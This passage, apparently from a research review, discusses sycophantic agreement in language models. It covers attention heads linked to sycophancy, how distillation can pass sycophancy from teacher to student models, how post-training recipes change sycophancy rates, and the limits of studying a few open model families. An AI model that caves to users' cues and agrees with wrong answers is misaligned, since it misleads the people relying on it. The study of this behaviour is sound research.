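Overlapping training data is another possible explanation. Pandey correctly argues that agreement across five laboratories rules out an explanation based on one laboratory's data, but the laboratories may still have trained on many of the same web pages. Ordinary text contains many conversations in which people defer to each other, and Gupta and colleagues found that most of their base models already follow cues in plain text.

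Models can also acquire behaviour from other models through *distillation*, the common practice of training an assistant on responses from an existing one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tested a version of this with the OLMo 3 pipeline. One "teacher" model wrote the preferred responses and another wrote the rejected ones, with teachers drawn from three families. The more sycophantic the preferred teacher was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became, even though the training data were neutral. The effect also appeared with six training objectives besides DPO.

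Distillation can therefore spread sycophantic behaviour across families. It is a less convincing explanation for the heads, since the Llama base model can use them before any post-training. However, the base model's pretraining data may have included text written by assistants, so distillation could still have played some part.

Models from different laboratories are not always independent. The DeepSeek model in Frank's comparison of directions is a 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its larger R1 model. By the definition used here, it belongs to the Qwen family, so its similarity to Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence of recurrence than a similarity between models from different families would be.

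To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to pretrain models that differ in only one respect, such as the architecture or the source of the training text, and compare their circuits. The assistant studies discussed here all start from released models, which differ in many ways.

### Why families differ

Different post-training recipes can make models with the same base behave very differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B assistant and the final Tülu 3 model start from the same weights, but Meta's has a susceptibility 0.15 to 0.16 lower on matched questions. A cue that raises the probability of the wrong option by 40 percentage points in Tülu would, on average, raise it by about 25 points in Meta's model.

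Even the direction of the effect may vary between recipes. In the plain-text comparison described earlier, the assistants caved significantly less than their base models in four of the six pairs, while the OLMo-2 7B assistant may have caved more than its base model. These four pairs cover only three families, because two are Qwen pairs.

The difference is much larger between two of Meta's 70B models. Llama-3.3 has the same base as Llama-3.1 but newer post-training, and Pandey reports that its rate of sycophantic agreement is 3.5%, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1. In Llama-3.1, 57 of the top 72 heads for sycophancy were also among the top 72 for false statements; in Llama-3.3, 51 were. Pandey concludes that training changed the behaviour but left the mechanism in place. That may well be true, but similar counts do not prove it by themselves, since the 51 heads need not be among the original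 57. Directly comparing the shared heads in the two models would give better evidence.

The effect of disabling individual heads also seems to depend on model size. Disabling the shared heads had the expected effect on Mistral-7B but not on the 70B Llama models, which Pandey attributes to redundancy, meaning that other heads can perform the same function. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models, each from the same generation, and found that the most influential single head had a weaker effect in the larger model of every pair. These findings and the result for Qwen-2.5 14B suggest that larger models distribute the computation across more heads. If so, searching for a handful of important heads may reveal less as models grow, even if the algorithm stays the same.

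### The models researchers can study

Most of the complete analyses cover small models. Gupta and colleagues' circuit experiments stop at 14 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues' at 9 billion, and Frank's full comparison at about 8 billion. Pandey traced connections between heads in models of 2 and 14 billion parameters. This required too much compute at 70 billion, so he relied on coarser tests there, such as patching all the shared heads together.

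Studies also repeatedly use the same few families. All four studies of sycophancy heads include a Llama and a Gemma model, so they are not four independent tests of whether a mechanism recurs. Convenience affects the choice of models too. Pandey says he could include only models that work with TransformerLens, a software library for experiments on internal activations.

Finding a mechanism in every one of a few model families still leaves a lot of uncertainty about how common it is. Suppose a share $p$ of all families have the mechanism, and researchers test four families chosen at random. The probability of finding it in all four is $p^4$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.47. Four successes are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a mechanism that is missing from half of all families. Real samples are less informative, because researchers choose families that are open, popular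 and similar in design.

The largest gap is in the evidence on closed frontier models. Outside researchers can prompt these models and read their responses, but cannot record or replace a head's output, or copy weights between checkpoints. Gupta and colleagues could query five of the models they studied only through an API, so they could run behavioural tests on them but not patching. The developers of closed models could run patching and weight-copying experiments on their own systems, but until they publish the results or give outsiders the necessary access, nobody else can check whether the heads found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen have counterparts in those models.
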